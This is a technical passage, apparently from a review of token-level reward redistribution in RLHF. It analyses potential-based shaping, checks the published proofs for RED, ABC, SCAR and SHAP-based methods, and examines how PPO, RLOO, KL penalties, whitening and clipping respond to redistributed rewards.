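
### The shaping theorem

Potential-based shaping starts with any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. It adds the change in potential to the reward at each step:

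$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

For a response of $T$ tokens, $s_1$ is the prompt and $s_{T+1}$ is the finished response. Suppose every finished response has a potential of 0. The discounted sum of the shaping terms is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} F_t = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1) = -\Phi(s_1)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains depends only on the prompt, so every policy's expected total shifts by the same amount and the optimal policies stay the same. This proves the theorem for text, whatever the potential.

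The cancellation also works from the middle of a response. From prefix $s_t$ onwards, the shaping terms add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so shaping lowers both $Q(s_t, y_t)$ and $V(s_t)$ by $\Phi(s_t)$. Their difference, the advantage, therefore stays the same for every token and every policy. A non-causal split can change the advantage even if it preserves the total reward, because a token can change the rewards of earlier tokens, and its own reward-to-go leaves those changes out. The section on PPO covers the consequences.

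In the film review, let the potential be 0 for the prompt, −2 after "slow", −1 after "slow but" and 0 for the finished review. With $\gamma = 1$, the shaping terms are −2, 1 and 1. Adding them to the terminal reward of (0, 0, 3) gives (−2, 1, 4), which is RED's split.

### Why the potential must end at zero

Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. No later step subtracts the last potential, so it stays in the total unless it is zero.

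Suppose the potential is 2 points for every word written so far. In the film review table, "moving" scores 2 and "slow moving" scores 1. If the potential is kept at the end of the response, the totals become 4 and 5, so the worse review gets the higher total. If the potential drops to 0 at the end, the two words of "slow moving" get shaping terms of +2 and −2, and the totals are 2 and 1 again.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits Grześ (2017) with the remedy of setting the potential to zero in every terminal state. The paper gives up the guarantee by not using this remedy, because learning may be faster without it.

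Without discounting, every finished response can have the same nonzero potential, because this adds the same amount to every response. Discounting makes the amount depend on the response's length, which the policy controls, so a nonzero constant no longer works. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and every finished response has a potential of 5, a 20-token response gains 4.1 points and a 200-token response gains 0.7.

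A response also ends when it hits the length limit. Suppose developers score such a response −10, and the prefix before its last token scores 2. RED should then give the last token −10 − 2 = −12. If the code instead adds −10 to the usual difference in prefix scores, the total also includes the score of the cut-off text, and the policy can reduce the penalty by writing text that scores well at the cutoff.

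### Potentials that change over time

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to potentials that depend on time as well as state, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential during training.

The cancellation works as long as each step subtracts exactly the number that the previous step added. In RLHF this is easy to ensure, because the reward model scores all prefixes of a finished response at once. Even if developers update the potential between batches, the terms within each response still cancel. Only the leftover $-\Phi(s_1)$ changes, and the critic has to adjust to it.

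A potential that depends on the action is riskier because the shaped value of an action becomes $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$, which can rank actions differently from $Q(s,a)$. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) notes that the policy must add the potential back before choosing an action. Suppose two words have values of 3 and 2 and potentials of 2 and 0. Their shaped values are 1 and 2, so a policy that skips the correction picks the worse word.

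### Which splits count as shaping

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves the converse that, unless one knows more about the environment, any change that isn't potential-based may lead to suboptimal policies, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later described the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

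For text, one does know more. Writing a token always leads to the same new prefix, and each prefix can arise in only one way. As a result, every causal conserving split is the terminal reward plus potential-based shaping. To see this, let the potential of an unfinished response be the sum of the token rewards so far:

$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) = \tilde r_1 + \dots + \tilde r_t$$

In a causal split, this sum depends only on the prefix, so it is a valid potential. Each token before the last receives the change in potential as its reward. A conserving split leaves $r(x,y) + c(x) - \Phi(s_T)$ for the last token, which is the terminal reward plus a shaping term whose final potential is $c(x)$. This final potential does not change the optimal policy because it is the same for every response to the prompt.

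The same construction fails for a non-causal split because the sum so far depends on tokens the policy hasn't written yet. Such a split can therefore preserve the optimal policy through equal totals, but not through shaping.

### Checking the published proofs

The table gives each paper's argument and the total reward for a response that scores $r$. The total for SCAR is based on the paper's statement that its Shapley values add up to $r$.

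| Method | Published argument | Total reward | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | Shaping and return equivalence | $r$ minus the prompt's score | Yes |
| ABC, added to the terminal reward | Shaping | $2r$ | No |
| ABC, mixed with the terminal reward | Shaping, if $\beta \neq 1$ | $r$ | No |
| SCAR | Cites shaping, proves equal totals | $r$ | No |
| SHAP and LIME shares | Shaping | $r$ | No |

In **RED**, the potential is the prefix score for unfinished text and 0 for a finished response. Mixing in the terminal reward multiplies the potential by $\beta_c$ and changes nothing else. Li and colleagues give two arguments that the optimal policy is unchanged, and both reach the right conclusion, but they don't say that the potential must end at zero. If it ended at the final score, as their description suggests, adding the shaping terms to the terminal reward would count the score twice.

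They also state that RED's rewards violate the Markov property because each one depends on two successive prefixes. But the longer prefix contains the shorter one, so each reward depends only on the current state and the chosen token, as the property requires. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that even a potential that uses the whole history of states would leave the optimal policy unchanged.

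One step in the paper's appendix is wrong, although the main result doesn't depend on it. The step makes each token's optimal probability proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(\tilde r_t/\beta)$, which omits the token's effect on what comes later. Under the terminal reward, this formula would leave every token except the last at its reference probability.

**ABC.** Chan and colleagues use the sum of the attention rewards so far as their potential. With the attention weights from the earlier example, the potential after "slow" is 0.6 if the review ends as "slow but moving" and −0.6 if it ends as "slow but dull". But a potential must be a function of the state, so it can't have two values for the same prefix. They note that greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, would make the ending predictable, and they suggest taking expectations when the policy samples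 at random. RLHF samples at random, but ABC computes its token rewards from the actual ending, not an average over endings.

The potential also ends at $r(x,y)$ instead of 0, so the additive version doubles the total reward, which weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Suppose $\beta = 2$ and the reference model writes only two reviews, one scoring 3 and the other 1, with equal probability. The optimal policy writes the better review 73% of the time under the terminal reward and 88% of the time under additive ABC.

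The mixed version's rewards add up to exactly $r(x,y)$ at every $\beta$ from 0 to 1, so the equal-totals argument shows that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Chan and colleagues extend their proof to the mixed version only for $\beta \neq 1$, when some terminal reward remains. But if the attention rewards were true shaping terms, they would add up to the same amount for every response to a prompt, and the policy would learn nothing about the score from training on them alone. Yet $\beta = 1$, which uses only the attention rewards, worked best on film reviews.

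In SCAR, Cao and colleagues set out to show that their reward has the form the shaping theorem requires, but they never name a potential. Instead, they prove that the split leaves each response's total reward unchanged, with the KL penalty included and $\gamma = 1$, which is enough to preserve the optimal policy.

The proof requires the Shapley values to add up to $r(x,y)$. If SCAR uses SHAP's output unchanged, their sum may differ from $r(x,y)$, and a longer response can gain points from its length alone. In the earlier example the gain was 2 points, which is enough for a long response that scores 3 to beat a short one that scores 4.

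**SHAP and LIME shares.** Koo and colleagues' method is sound, but their proof has more gaps than ABC's. They claim the guarantee for every additive explanation method. Their proof has the same two problems as ABC's because it also uses the sum of the token scores so far as the potential. It also allows the token scores to add up to only approximately the reward, and small errors can reverse the order of two responses with similar scores.

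However, training uses softmax shares instead of those raw token scores. The shares add up to 1, as do the mixing weights, so the total is exactly $r(x,y)$ as long as the terminal part arrives only at the last token. The Bayesian search can therefore try different mixing weights without changing the objective.

### A method that meets the conditions

PaCPO, the method in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), splits a reward over the turns of a conversation instead of over tokens. It uses potential-based shaping, with the potential set to 0 at the start and end of the conversation. In the task, two agents with private information have to agree on a plan. For example, Leo may need to present a client pitch, but only Maya knows whether she can attend. After the conversation, a program checks whether the plan works (0.8 points), and a language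 model checks whether the conversation supports it (0.2 points).

After each turn, PaCPO asks the agent, outside the conversation, which plan it would record at that point. The potential is 0.25 if that plan would work, and 0.35 if, in addition, the plan from a parallel conversation with a different private fact would not work here.

Suppose a four-turn conversation earns the full reward of 1, and the agent learns in the second turn whether Maya can attend. The potentials after the four turns are 0, 0.35, 0.35 and 0, so the turns get rewards of 0, 0.35, 0 and 0.65. If the agent instead spoils the plan in the last turn and earns nothing, that turn gets −0.35, which cancels the earlier reward.

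The tentative plan involves chance, and the parallel conversation isn't part of the agent's state. But neither depends on the agent's own later turns, so both add noise without favouring any choice.

PaCPO succeeded on 68 of the 240 test tasks (28.3%), compared with 60 (25.0%) for PPO with the terminal reward. This difference could easily be due to chance. PaCPO also checks plans during the conversation, which gives it information that the terminal reward doesn't contain.

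### Ways to lose the guarantee

Discounting makes the timing of a reward matter. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at token 100 is worth $0.99^{99}$, or about 0.37, at token 1. Two conserving splits can then disagree about which response is best:

| Response | Score | Discounted terminal reward | Discounted uniform split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 4 | 1.48 | 2.54 |
| 20 tokens | 2 | 1.65 | 1.82 |

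The terminal reward favours the short response, while the uniform split favours the long one. RED has a related problem, because it subtracts prefix scores without discounting them. If $p_t$ is the prefix score after token $t$, the discounted total is

$$\gamma^{T-1} p_T - p_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^{t-1} p_t$$

The last term rewards the policy for keeping its unfinished text highly rated. Using $\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ as the shaping term removes that term. Li and colleagues define $\gamma$ as less than 1 but sum the rewards without discounting, so their proof covers only $\gamma = 1$.

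Attributions that don't sum to the score can also change which response is best. Occlusion gives a total of 0 to the earlier response that states the correct answer twice, even though that response scores 3. It therefore ranks below a one-sentence response that scores 1 and receives a total of 1.

Clipping each token's reward has a similar effect. (PPO's clipping of the probability ratio is a separate step.) RED gives "slow but moving" rewards of −2, 1 and 4, and "but moving" rewards of 0 and 2. If a developer limits every reward to between −2 and 2, the totals change from 3 and 2 to 1 and 2, so the worse review gets the higher total. Clipping the whole score instead would leave both reviews at 2.

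A bonus for every token is more likely to change the optimal policy than a bonus for every response, because its total grows with the response's length. The printed algorithm for Grad2Reward's mathematics experiment adds 1 point to every solution, which doesn't change the optimal policy. A bonus of 0.01 per token adds 5 points to a 500-token response and almost nothing to a very short one. Subtracting the average token reward, a common normalisation step, can accidentally create such a per-token bonus or penalty.

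### Weighting the advantage

Some methods leave the score whole and weight the advantage instead. With an advantage $A$ for the whole response and a weight $w_t$ for each token, the update is proportional to

$$A \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Neither of the two arguments applies, because both compare rewards and these methods don't change the reward. They change the direction of the update.

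DATC's weights average 1, so the total credit, $A \sum_t w_t$, is the same as with equal weights. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note the same property of their method, MRTPO, in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*. But each token's gradient points in its own direction, so moving credit from one token to another generally changes the update.

In the earlier example for DATC, a token with a directional credit of 1 had a weight of 1.79 when the response's advantage was 1, and 0.39 when it was −1. Suppose the token has no real effect, so the responses that contain it have advantages of 1 and −1 equally often. With equal weights, the updates cancel on average. With DATC's weights, the average update is $(1.79 - 0.39)/2 = 0.70$, so the token becomes more likely. This bias is intentional and speeds up learning when the reward model's gradient is accurate for the token, but it reinforces a useless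 or harmful token when the gradient is wrong.

Weighting can also change where training settles. GRPO applies its KL penalty in the loss, outside the advantage. At the best trade-off between score and penalty, their gradients cancel. If the weights change only the score's gradient, the two no longer cancel, and the policy moves away from that trade-off.

P2T departs further from the guarantees, because the total it adds to the advantages grows with the response's length.

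Lafuente-Mercado (2026) acknowledges in *ARCA* that unequal weights bias the gradient, but argues that lower variance may justify the bias. The paper compared equal weights with four other weightings on 200 mathematics problems, with one training run per weighting. When the model gave its most likely answer, equal weights had the highest accuracy, at 62%, and the others ranged from 52% to 60%.

MRTPO had better results. It trains on several rewards at once and weights each token by how much the model's predictions change when it is given the information behind a reward, such as an error message. On database queries, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2% accuracy with MRTPO and 71.6% when each reward's advantage was spread evenly over the tokens.

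### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorems compare policies by their expected reward-model score, so shaping preserves only the reward model's ranking of policies, including its mistakes. Li and colleagues overstate this when they write that shaping preserves alignment with human preferences throughout training.

The theorems also concern only the best possible policy, which a training run may not reach. Chan and colleagues conclude that ABC has no downside for reaching a reward-maximising policy, but they assume that training converges on an optimal policy. Cao and colleagues trained film-review policies under two rewards with the same totals and report final average scores of 6.86 and 9.27.

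Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that learn action values, shaping has the same effect as starting those values at the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the values. Enough experience can correct a bad guess, but the theorem doesn't limit how much experience that takes.

A conserving split changes the expected total reward only by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient, local optima and best policy stay the same. If PPO could compute that gradient exactly, splitting the score would not affect the result or speed of training. Any benefit or harm must come from how PPO estimates the gradient from a limited number of responses and an imperfect critic.

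## How PPO uses redistributed rewards

PPO estimates the gradient from a batch of sampled responses. The estimate depends on $\lambda$, the critic's predictions, and which rewards count towards each token. A causal split affects the estimate very differently from a non-causal one.

### How far a reward reaches

Rearranging the GAE formula separates the rewards from the critic's predictions:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k r_{t+k} \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k\, V(s_{t+k+1}) \;-\; V(s_t)$$

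A reward that arrives $k$ tokens later has weight $\lambda^k$ in a token's advantage. Li and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$ for RED, as Huang's team did for ordinary PPO. The table shows how much a final score of 3 adds directly to the advantage of earlier tokens at this value of $\lambda$.

| Tokens before the end | Weight | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.23 |
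| 100 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| 200 | 0.00004 | 0.0001 |

The score has almost no direct effect on the advantage of a token 200 places from the end. That advantage is a weighted average of the critic's predictions after the token, minus the critic's prediction just before it. The next 20 predictions get 64% of the weight, so the score can influence the token only if the critic has already learned to predict it.

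Training the critic involves the same difficulty. PPO usually trains it towards the $\lambda$-return, which is the advantage estimate plus the critic's earlier prediction. For tokens far from the end of the response, this target consists almost entirely of the critic's predictions at later tokens. The critic therefore tends to learn to predict the score near the end first, then at earlier tokens over many updates. Because the critic is a neural network that shares parameters across positions, this can happen faster.

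*S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes a different problem with weak critics. If the critic's predictions are small compared with the score, most tokens get an advantage with the same sign as the score, so one update pushes them all in the same direction. But the paper's approximation leaves out $\lambda$, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, only the last few dozen tokens get much of the score.

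A dense reward arrives sooner than a terminal one. If the uniform split spreads a score of 3 over 500 tokens, each token gets 0.006. For most of the response, the weights on upcoming rewards add up to about 20, so the direct contribution is about 0.12. This is only 4% of the score, but it is over a thousand times what the terminal reward contributes 200 tokens from the end.

Chan and colleagues tested the effect of length by restricting film reviews to four ranges, from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. With the terminal reward, training became less stable as reviews got longer, and some runs reached a good policy and then lost it. Successful runs with longer reviews did about as well as those with short ones. Training remained stable with all the dense rewards, including the uniform split. The published settings don't include $\lambda$, but if it were 0.95, the final score's weight at the first token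 would fall from 0.28 for a 25-token review to 0.0005 for a 150-token review. Chan and colleagues did not search extensively for better PPO settings, so a higher $\lambda$ might have prevented some of the failures.

### A causal split changes only the critic

A causal conserving split is the terminal reward plus the change in some potential $\Phi$. If $V'$ is the critic trained with the split, the residual at token $t$ is

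$$\delta'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + V'(s_{t+1}) - V'(s_t)$$

The advantages depend on the potential $\Phi$ and the critic $V'$ only through their sum, $V' + \Phi$. PPO with the redistributed rewards therefore computes the same advantages, for every $\lambda$, as PPO with the terminal reward and a critic that predicts $V' + \Phi$.

In the film review, the original critic predicted 1 from the prompt, 0 after "slow" and 2 after "slow but". RED's potentials at those points are 0, −2 and −1. A critic that adjusts for them predicts 1, 2 and 3 instead, and RED's rewards of −2, 1 and 4 produce these residuals:

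| Word | RED reward | Prediction before | Prediction after | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | −2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| but | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| moving | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The terminal reward gave exactly the same residuals. Li and colleagues prove in their appendix that shaping leaves the exact advantages unchanged, and then conclude that it allows faster convergence. That doesn't follow, because if the advantages are the same, so are the updates, and any gain has to come from the critic's errors or its starting point.

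Wiewiora proved the corresponding equivalence between shaping and starting values for Q-learning with a table of action values. The learner with shaped rewards and the learner with adjusted starting values also behave identically if their choices depend only on the differences between action values, as they do under almost all standard policies. Wiewiora states that the result extends to other TD methods but leaves continuous states, where learners generalise between similar states, for later work.

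The same argument applies to PPO's critic, even if it is a neural network. Suppose one PPO run uses RED, while another keeps the terminal reward and adds the frozen prefix score to the critic's output. With matching initial parameters and random seeds, the two runs have the same residuals, critic errors and updates throughout. RED is therefore equivalent to giving PPO a critic that starts with the prefix score and learns a correction to it.

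Stiennon's team already gave PPO a similar first guess by starting the critic from the reward model's parameters. If the scalar head is copied too, the critic's first predictions are the prefix scores, so ordinary PPO starts from the same point as RED with a critic that predicts zero. Using RED with this copied critic would count the prefix score twice, so the combined prediction after "slow but" would be −2 instead of −1. A fair test of RED would vary the reward and the critic's starting point separately.

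*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for Wiewiora's equivalence "unrealistically strict". An ordinary critic has no frozen prefix score attached, so under RED it has to learn $V - \Phi$ instead of $V$. This is easier if the prefix score is a good forecast, because $V - \Phi$ is then small. If the prefix score jumps by about 3 points from one token to the next, as in the standard Llama reward model that Nikulkov measured, the critic has to reproduce every jump to cancel it, and any jumps it misses become noise in the advantages.

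Even a perfect potential may not help the agent. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* set the potential to the optimal values on a 25-by-25 grid and found that whether the agent could use it depended on the agent's initial action values.

The evidence on RED's stability is mixed. The earlier version of the paper reports that RED fluctuated much less than ordinary PPO, while the published version reports slightly more variability with RED.

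### The prefix score as a baseline

At $\lambda = 1$, the effect of RED is easy to see. The differences in prefix score from token $t$ onwards add up to

$$\sum_{k \ge t} \tilde r_k = r(x,y) - r(x,y_{<t})$$

In the film review, the three words get 3, 5 and 4, which are the full score of 3 minus the prefix scores of 0, −2 and −1. In reinforcement learning, a quantity subtracted this way is called a baseline. A baseline that depends only on the prefix doesn't change the expected gradient, because it subtracts the same amount for every candidate next token.

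A baseline can still make the estimate more or less noisy. Suppose that after "slow but" the policy is equally likely to write "moving", for a final score of 3, or "charming", for a final score of 1. The expected final score is 2, and the prefix score is −1.

| Baseline | Weight if "moving" | Weight if "charming" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Prefix score (−1) | 4 | 2 |
| Expected final score (2) | 1 | −1 |

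"Moving" is 2 higher than "charming" in every row, so the average update is the same in each case. With the expected score as the baseline, each sample pushes the policy in the right direction. With the prefix score as the baseline, a batch that happens to contain only "charming" makes that word more likely, and the increase is twice as large as with no baseline. The prefix score helps when it predicts the final score well, and a trained critic can correct it when it doesn't.

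At lower values of $\lambda$, a misleading prefix score can reverse the sign of a token's advantage as well as add noise. In the earlier example, "I couldn't recommend it more", RED gives "couldn't", "recommend" and "it" −1 each and "more" +6. If the critic still predicts zero everywhere, the advantage of "couldn't" is 3 at $\lambda = 1$, about 2.3 at 0.95 and −1 at 0. If 50 neutral tokens came between "it" and the reversal at "more", the advantage at $\lambda = 0.95$ would be about −2.5, and PPO would make "couldn't" less likely even though it led to a good review. A critic that had learned to predict the reversal would prevent this.

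In RED, the score of the bare prompt is left over and enters only the first token's reward. Li and colleagues suggest that it encourages exploration on promising prompts, but it can directly affect only the first token's advantage, and the critic can learn to cancel it. Their test of its importance is also confounded, because spreading the prompt's score evenly over the response gives each of $T$ tokens a share of $1/T$, which makes the rewards depend on the response's final length. This variant is therefore non-causal, which could account for some of its lower test score.

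He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, generalise the point about unbiased gradients. They suppose that true token rewards exist, depend only on the prefix and the chosen token, and add up to the response's score after any discounting. They prove that, under these assumptions, the response's score alone gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, so token rewards are not needed for that purpose, though they may still reduce noise. They also ask whether methods such as ABC improve on PPO because they work at the token level or because they use extra information.

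### The bias of non-causal splits

PPO weights a token by its own reward and the rewards after it, and leaves out the rewards of earlier tokens. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, gives the precise reason why this normally works. For a reward $r_k$ at an earlier token $k < t$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\; r_k\big] = 0$$

Fixing the prefix also fixes $r_k$, which can therefore come outside the average. The remaining factor, the average gradient of the log-probability, is zero because the probabilities of all candidates always sum to 1. Holzleitner, Gruber and colleagues (2020) also assume causality when they derive PPO's gradient in *Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER*.

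A non-causal split breaks this condition, because the choice of token $t$ can change the rewards of earlier tokens. Siboni doesn't discuss reward redistribution, but the consequence for a conserving split follows directly. Let $P_t$ be the sum of the rewards for the tokens before $t$. Even if the critic predicts the reward-to-go perfectly, PPO's expected advantage for $y_t$ is

$$A(s_t, y_t) - \Big(\mathbb{E}[P_t \mid s_t, y_t] - \mathbb{E}[P_t \mid s_t]\Big)$$

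where $A$ is the true advantage. If a token raises the rewards of earlier tokens, PPO undervalues it by the same amount.

Take a response of two tokens, the first of which is always the same. The second is "good" or "medium", with equal probability.

| Second token | Score | First token's reward | Second token's reward | True advantage | PPO's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.25 | −0.15 |
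| medium | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.25 | +0.15 |

The average score is 0.75, so "good" is better than average by 0.25. But PPO evaluates "good" using only the second token's own reward, which averages 0.25, so it treats "good" as worse than average by 0.15. The 0.4 difference went to the first token, whose probability can't change here.

More samples don't help, because if the policy writes "good" with probability $p$, PPO's advantage for it is $-0.3(1-p)$, which is negative until $p$ reaches 1. Training drives the policy towards "medium", which scores 0.5, even though the token rewards add up correctly and writing "good" is still optimal under the split. The guarantee about optimal policies therefore doesn't ensure that PPO moves towards them.

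Mixing in some terminal reward reduces the bias. If the split has weight $\beta$, PPO's advantage for "good" is $0.25 - 0.4\beta$, which is positive as long as $\beta$ is below 0.625. Averaging the first token's reward over both endings removes the bias. That token then gets 0.5 either way, and the second gets the remaining 0.5 or 0. But this makes the split causal, and for real text it requires sampling and scoring many endings for each prefix.

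The same bias explains why Shapley values encouraged repeating a correct answer in the earlier example. The repeated sentence earns 1.5, while stopping earns nothing more. If both choices are equally likely, PPO gives repetition an advantage of +0.75, although its true advantage is zero.

The uniform split has a similar problem with length. Suppose a response scores 3 whether it ends at the tenth token or continues to the twentieth. The reward-to-go at the tenth token is 0.3 if the response ends there, but 1.65 if it continues, because 11 of the 20 equal shares are still to come. PPO therefore favours the longer response. If both responses score −3, PPO favours the shorter one. The reward model's arbitrary zero point can therefore affect response length under this and any other split that assigns percentages of the score, including ABC's.

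The size of the bias in practice is unknown. The bias depends on how strongly a token's choice changes the earlier rewards, and the two-token example is deliberately extreme. On film reviews, ABC worked best at $\beta = 1$, where no terminal reward offsets the bias, so faster learning may outweigh it. One could measure the bias by sampling several endings from the same prefix and checking how much the rewards of the prefix tokens vary with the next token.

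### ABC's lower value loss

On the dialogue task, Chan and colleagues found that ABC greatly reduced the value loss, which measures how far the critic's predictions are from their targets. They explain that dense rewards lower the variance of the $\lambda$-returns, so the critic learns faster and gives the policy better gradient estimates.

But the value loss can fall without the critic learning anything more about the score, because the split changes what the critic has to predict. At $\lambda = 1$, the target at every token is the full score under the terminal reward, but under the uniform split it shrinks steadily towards zero along the response. This also shrinks the random variation in the target, so the squared error that no critic could avoid falls to about a third on average. ABC's targets shrink too, at a rate that depends on the attention weights.

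Chan and colleagues also used value clipping with a range of 0.2, which discourages the critic from moving a prediction by more than 0.2 while it trains on one batch. If the critic's predictions start near zero and a film review scores 8, they need around 40 batches to reach the target under the terminal reward. Under a dense reward, the targets late in the response are much closer to zero, so the critic can reach them sooner.

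A more direct test would add the critic's prediction to the rewards already given and compare the sum with the average score of sampled endings. This would compare the critics for both rewards in the same units and show which one predicts the score better. Chan and colleagues also expect a more accurate critic to make the policy gradient less biased. Greater accuracy would reduce the bias from the critic's errors, but not the bias from leaving out rewards that a later token changed.

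### Why RLOO shouldn't respond to RED

RLOO uses only a response's total reward, and RED changes that total only by subtracting the prompt's score. Suppose the three film reviews score 3, 1 and −1, and the bare prompt scores 1. With RED, the totals are 2, 0 and −2. The first review's advantage is $2 - (-1) = 3$, the same as without RED, because the prompt's score cancels when RLOO subtracts the other responses' average. RLOO with RED should therefore be the same algorithm as plain RLOO.

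Li and colleagues nevertheless report that RLOO with RED had a higher test reward and a lower training reward than plain RLOO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the version with RED won 52% of direct comparisons on Nectar, and plain RLOO won 31.5%. If there were 200 comparisons, as the rounding suggests, that margin is about three standard errors. On TL;DR, the result was 50% to 48%.

The runs may have used the same algorithm and differed only by chance. The standard error covers variation between prompts but not between training runs, and two runs with different random seeds can produce different policies.

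Alternatively, the team may have changed RLOO to use the token rewards. If they weighted each token by its reward-to-go, RED would act as a baseline, with the same average gradient but different noise. If they weighted each token by its own reward alone, the objective would change, and RLOO would penalise words like "couldn't" in the earlier example. That could also explain the lower training reward. The paper's pseudocode doesn't show whether or how RLOO used the token rewards, because it leaves the reinforcement learning step as a comment.

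The listed settings give a top-k of 1 for generating responses, which means always choosing the most likely token. This is probably a misprint, because all four responses to a prompt would then be identical and RLOO would have nothing to learn from.

Lafuente-Mercado's method and P2T also work without a critic. Lafuente-Mercado multiplies the shared advantage by token weights that add up to 1 in each response, so long responses don't produce larger updates just because they have more tokens. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* recommends giving P2T's token rewards a smaller weight, or one that grows during training, when the process reward model is less reliable.

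### The KL penalty

Splitting the score over the tokens doesn't change its total relative to the KL penalty, but it changes which of the two a token receives first. Li and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.02 for question answering and summarisation. With that coefficient, a token that is 1.65 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model receives a penalty of 0.01.

If the next tokens all have a KL penalty that large, they lower the advantage by up to 0.2 at $\lambda = 0.95$. A terminal score of 3 that arrives 200 tokens later raises it by only 0.0001. Until the critic learns to predict the score, updates on early tokens therefore mostly push the policy back towards the reference model. Splitting the score uniformly over 500 tokens raises its contribution to the advantage to 0.12, which is similar in size to the penalty's effect.

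With RED, the reward at a typical token can instead be much larger than the KL penalty. If prefix scores change by about 3 points at such a token, the reward there is 300 times the penalty. Most of these changes cancel later, but they can cause large updates early in training, before the critic adjusts. This would fit the sharp early rise in KL divergence that Li and colleagues observed, although their experiments don't isolate the cause.

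### Whitening and clipping

Whitening rescales the rewards in a batch to a standard deviation of 1. Some versions also subtract the mean from each token's reward, which creates the per-token penalty or bonus mentioned in the previous section. With a mean of 0.006, a 500-token response loses 3 points and a 50-token response loses 0.3, so training favors shorter responses. If the mean is negative, training favors longer ones.

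This length effect is the same for every split with the same totals, because the mean depends only on the total reward and the number of tokens. A constant subtracted from every reward accumulates over all the remaining tokens. Subtracting the mean from the advantages, which is also common, does not cause this effect, because the constant counts only once in each advantage and acts as a baseline.

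Dividing token rewards by their standard deviation scales them by an amount that depends on how the score is split. Take a batch of 500-token responses whose scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The token rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.14 under the terminal reward, because a few are large and the rest are zero, and 0.002 under the uniform split. After division, the average response's rewards total about 21 under the terminal reward and 1,500 under the uniform split. If the KL penalty is added after the division, it is therefore about 70 times weaker relative to the score under the uniform split than under the terminal reward. If the penalty is already part of the rewards, its relative strength stays the same. Chan and colleagues switched off reward whitening, score normalisation and score clipping in all three tasks, so this doesn't affect their results.

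PPO's clipping, which limits how far a token's probability moves, narrows the differences that a split creates between tokens, especially when the split puts most of the reward on a few of them. Clipping has little effect in the first pass over a batch because the policy has barely changed. In later passes, a token with an advantage of 10 may reach the limit of 1.2 times its old probability and stop contributing, while a token with an advantage of 1 continues to gain. Chan and colleagues trained on each batch 4 times for film reviews and summaries and 10 times for dialogue.

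*Credit Where It Matters* (2026) redistributes a shared advantage over the commands issued by a command-line agent, and notes that this can change the gradient, its size and the clipped objective. Longer steps also contribute more to the update, because the loss averages over tokens.

RED's printed algorithm clips the probability ratio to the reference model instead of the ratio to the policy that sampled the response. With this formula, a token with a positive advantage would stop contributing to the update once it was 20% more likely than under the reference model. That is hard to reconcile with the reported rise in KL divergence, so the formula may contain a notation error.

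### When the tokenisers differ

Chan and colleagues leave to future work the case where the reward model and the policy use different tokenisers. If the reward model's tokeniser splits "moving" into two tokens and the policy's keeps it as one, developers can add the two rewards and assign the sum to the single token.

Suppose the policy writes "moving" as two tokens, "mov" and "ing", while the reward model has a single token for the whole word. Giving each piece half the reward keeps the total correct but makes the redistribution non-causal, because the reward for "mov" then depends on whether the policy continues with "ing" or, say, "ie". If the redistribution over the reward model's tokens was causal, giving the whole reward to "ing" keeps it causal and avoids the bias that an even split would introduce.

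## Whether token scores mark where a response goes wrong

The uniform split made training more stable in Chan and colleagues' film-review experiments, even though it contains no information about individual tokens. Better training therefore doesn't show that a split found the right tokens. Showing that takes other evidence about whether the token scores describe what the reward model used, whether the reward model reacts to the actual error, and whether the marked token was the decision that caused the error.

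A mistake early in a response can make a later sentence false. Suppose someone asks which mission first landed people on the Moon and who commanded it, and the policy writes "Apollo 12. Its commander was Neil Armstrong." The wrong choice is "12". The second sentence would have been true after "Apollo 11", but it is false here because Armstrong didn't command Apollo 12.

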